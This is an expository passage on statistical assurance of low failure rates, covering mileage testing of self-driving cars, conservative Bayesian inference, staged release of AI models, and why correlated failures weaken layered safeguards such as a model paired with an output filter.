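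If self-driving cars caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, showing that they were safer would take about 5 billion miles of driving, during which about 43 deaths would occur.

Zhao and colleagues report that Google once presented 1.4 million miles of road testing to the US Congress as evidence of safety. That was about 0.5% of the RAND distance. Even with no deaths in 1.4 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 200 times the rate for human drivers.

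A commercial fleet collects miles much faster. If 10,000 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 275 million miles in under seven months. But a company can run such a fleet only after someone has decided that the cars are safe enough to carry passengers.

### Starting from one belief

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require a complete prior. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

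Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, perhaps because a simple, well-checked safety system can stop the car. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than the human one. For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts 90% probability at a hundredth of the human rate, the highest rate the belief allows, and the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is most likely to have such a record.

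If θ is the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p0 is the limit to certify, the odds that the car meets the limit after n clean miles are at least

[θ/(1 − θ)] × e^(n(p0 − ε)).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test needs

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(p0 − ε)

clean miles. For θ = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747 and n is 69 million. The last column of the table applies the same formula to an AI system with a limit of one failure in a million queries, where the belief is that the rate is at most one in 100 million.

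| Confidence before testing | Clean miles needed | Clean queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 750,000 |
| Rule of three, no prior belief | 275 million | 3.0 million |

The assessor's prior belief reduces the number of miles needed. The 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who starts below about 50% needs more miles than RAND's method requires. A 90% belief that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is strong, and Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved how to justify such beliefs.

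The method also never supports a claim stricter than ε, however many clean miles the car drives, because the belief gives no information about rates below ε.

If a single death occurred, the theorem with the 90% belief would require about 1.6 billion miles in total, compared with about 435 million by the classical method. Zhao and colleagues assume that the death rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines can fail however good the software is. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90% probability at that minimum. Under that prior, a good car would almost never cause a death, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

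The calculation treats each mile as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao's version of the method, described earlier, allows for doubt about independence.

### Releasing a system in stages

A developer that answers 100 million queries a day can send 1% of them to a new model and collect a million trials a day. Three days without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below one in a million, provided the developer detects every failure. Certifying a rate below one in 100 million takes 300 days at 1% of traffic, or three days at full traffic. The developer may therefore be tempted to use the first few days without a failure to justify sending the new model a larger share of traffic.

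Bishop and colleagues worked out how much larger, using self-driving vehicles as their example. The assessor states a probability that the vehicle's software has no dangerous fault, so that its failure rate is zero. They then find the worst-case prior for the remaining probability and calculate a minimum chance that the next period will also be free of failures.

If the assessor starts with a 90% belief that the system has no fault, n clean trials give at least a 94% chance that the next 5n will be clean. The chance is lowest when a faulty system would fail about once in 2.7n trials. At that rate, a faulty system has a 69% chance of getting through the first n trials without failing, but will probably fail at least once in the next 5n.

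| Further use, as a multiple of clean use so far | Belief in no fault needed for 95% confidence | Chance that further use is clean, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 | 82% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 93% | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% |

Confidence about a period much longer than the failure-free record has to come almost entirely from the prior belief. The record contributes much more to confidence about a short extension, so Bishop and colleagues recommend expanding deployment in steps, each justified by the failure-free operation before it.

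Suppose the developer is 92% sure that the model never produces some severe failure, and wants 95% confidence at each step. After a million clean queries on the first day, at 1% of traffic, the model can answer 5 million on the second day, 30 million on the third and all 100 million on the fourth, as long as no failure appears. The rule of three is much less reassuring, because after the 36 million clean queries of the first three days it still allows about eight failures a day at full traffic.

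The chance that a whole release succeeds can be lower than 95% even if each step has a 95% chance of success. After the first day, the chance that the next three days all pass without a failure is at least 92%, barely more than the original belief. With a uniform prior, each step could add only a nineteenth of the queries answered so far to keep a 95% chance of success, and reaching full traffic would take about 147 daily steps. The chance of completing them all without a failure would be about 1 in 1,900.

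A growing fleet also uses up the assurance faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which gives 95% confidence in another 600 mishap-free vehicle-months. That would last ten years with the same five vehicles, but about ten months if ten new vehicles join every month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the assured period above 15 months.

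### What a staged release requires

A language model's failure rate is almost never exactly zero, so Bishop and colleagues instead allow a belief that the rate is low enough to cause almost no failures in the period being considered. On a day with 100 million queries, keeping the chance of a failure below 1% requires a rate below 10⁻¹⁰, which is hard to justify. In the earlier example of 1,000 real attempts a day to get help with a weapon, a rate of one in 100,000 attempts is enough to meet the same 1% limit.

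The developer must also notice failures. If users report only one failure in 1,000, a million queries without a report give the same bound as 1,000 perfectly graded trials, and the model would fail about 1,000 times on average before the first report. Some harms, such as the effects of bad medical advice, may not appear for weeks, after the four-day schedule has ended.

Staged release is also suitable only when the failures it exposes are tolerable. If 1% of traffic is a million queries a day, a model that fails once in a million queries will fail about once a day at that stage. This is a reasonable way to discover rude replies or wrong refunds. For a failure that must not happen even once, a small release lowers the risk but does not remove it.

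Early deployment data can predict later failure rates only if the early users resemble the later ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter driving, and note that a single test car can't sample every region where a fleet will operate. If a developer offers a model first to trusted customers, a clean record is weak evidence of how the model will handle attackers who get access later. A random 1% of all users is a better sample, but they have only a few days to find new attacks.

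Finally, the system must stay the same. Zhao and colleagues studied 528 cases over 51 months in which human drivers took over from Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo kept updating the cars, so the researchers used statistical models that assume improvement. For the end of the period, these models forecast a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. Zhao and colleagues warn that if the latest update made the cars much worse, such a forecast would not show it until the cars failed again.

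According to Bishop and colleagues, the old version's clean record still counts if a developer can show that an update, such as the output filter in the earlier example, does not make the system less safe.

The method of Bishop and colleagues relies on the belief that the system has no fault, so a single mishap removes all the confidence it provides. Even a good system eventually fails if enough people use it, so Bishop and colleagues recommend the method for the early stage of a large deployment, or for the whole life of a small fleet doing simple work, such as trucks in a mine.

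### Whether other evidence can carry the rest

Civil aviation relies mainly on evidence other than testing. Western regulators ask developers to show that they followed approved engineering practices, and do not ask for a statistical demonstration that flight software meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that the large amount of safety-critical software in use shows that such practices work.

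A good safety record takes years of use to build, and it may not apply to a new product. Littlewood and Strigini use Laplace's formula to estimate how much a good development process is worth. If a company's last ten products all met their targets and the company has no other evidence, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones and that the company knows the old ones succeeded. The US National Academies concluded that even an organization with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

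Combining different kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect a dramatic improvement. A good development process justifies only a moderately strong prior, and a feasible amount of testing adds little to it when the target failure rate is extremely low. AI developers also face the problem that each new generation of models may behave differently from the last.

Ashmore's case for measuring reliability holds even if extreme targets cannot be reached. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and the mechanical part fails once in 100 uses. A separate component with no backup fails once in 100,000. If engineers assume the program almost never fails, the separate component looks like the weak point. But if the evidence supports only a program failure rate of one in 100, the program and its backup fail together once in 10,000 uses, assuming their failures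 are unrelated, and deserve attention first. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to make that decision.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards can underestimate the combined rate when both can fail for the same reason. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one request in 1,000, and a filter misses one dangerous reply in 1,000. The combined rate is one in a million only if the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

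Testers also cannot easily check for such overlap. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would coincide about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a safer calculation for a backup simple enough that it may have no faults, described in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. If the main system fails once in 1,000 requests and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault, the chance that both fail on a request is at most one in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a fault-free backup stops every failure and whether the backup is fault-free does not depend on which request arrives, but the assessor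 must still justify the 1%.

This calculation suits safeguards that engineers may be able to prove correct, such as the block on deleting files in the earlier example. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system for them from the start. The calculation offers no benefit when the filter is itself a neural network, because such a filter almost certainly has some faults. The developer then has to test the model and the filter together, and needs as many clean trials as for a single system.
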